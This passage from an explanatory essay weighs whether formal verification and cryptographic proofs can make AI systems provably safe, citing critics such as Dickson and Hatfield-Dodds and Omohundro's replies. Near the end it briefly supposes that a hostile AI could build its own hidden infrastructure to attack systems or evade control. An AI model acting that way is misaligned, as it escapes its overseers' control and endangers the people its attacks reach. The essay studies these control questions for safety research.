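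Their own proposal depends on unproven claims of this kind. Its secure hardware would check digital signatures, and no one has proved that forging signatures is infeasible for any scheme. A machine that obeys only signed orders is therefore provably safe only if a hardness assumption is true. The designers could use unconditionally secure tags instead, but each machine would then need a supply of secret key.

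### Specifying harm and modelling the world

The best-known objections concern the physical world. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that formal proofs start from fully specified rules, and argues that we are far from having a complete set of rules for physics, chemistry or biology. Dickson adds that even with such rules, a program would rarely have models and measurements good enough to derive strong guarantees. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an earlier objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories.

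Steve Omohundro replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physicists do have a complete theory of everyday phenomena, in general relativity and the Standard Model of particle physics. He also said that engineers don't need to verify every possible system, because they can design new ones to be easy to verify.

His second point is stronger than his first. Another commenter answered that nobody can derive something as ordinary as the freezing of water from particle physics without also using observations of water. Engineers use different approximations for different materials, and add safety margins for what the approximations miss. A proof about a physical device would have to include all those approximations as assumptions.

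Defining harm may be even harder than modelling physics. A commenter in the same discussion gave the example of a program that controls two motors. A programmer can prove that it never runs them in opposite directions at once. But suppose the program also sends ordinary requests over the internet, and one sequence of them triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database. A specification that ruled this out would have to describe every system the program might affect, including bugs nobody has found.

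Safety is harder still to prove for living things. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that DNA synthesis machines should require a proof that what they make is safe. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works on software testing, says this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

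When a commenter questioned how much Omohundro's proposals could prove, Omohundro described a narrower goal of protecting infrastructure against AI attacks. This would include proving that a particular class of attackers can't make a device leak its keys. One critic replied that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure somewhere hidden. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem. His long-term plan requires every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he expects the greatest danger to come before that infrastructure exists.

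### Which part of the comparison with cryptography holds?

The comparison holds within a proof's model. A correct proof that a program never reveals a key covers every input an attacker could send, including inputs that only a superintelligence would think of. People can also rely on such a proof without trusting whoever wrote it.

The security of a one-time pad is easier to describe than the harmlessness of DNA. The pad has an unusually simple model, in which the attacker sees one string of bits and tries to learn something about another. Its users need to ensure only that the key is random, secret and used once, and the Soviets still failed to do so. "This DNA is harmless" has no comparably exact definition, and the list of conditions it depends on has no obvious end.

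Some physical safeguards are closer to the cryptographic case. The claim "This machine makes only DNA sequences that carry a valid signature from the health ministry" is mostly about strings of bits, so engineers could prove much of it, given assumptions about the hardware and the signature scheme. The ministry would still have to decide which sequences are dangerous, and the proof wouldn't show whether it had decided correctly.

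Hardness assumptions also protect anyone who hides something from a checker, so they don't inherently favour defenders. Instead of searching for it, the checker can demand a proof that it isn't there, but only if somebody can specify exactly what the proof must rule out.
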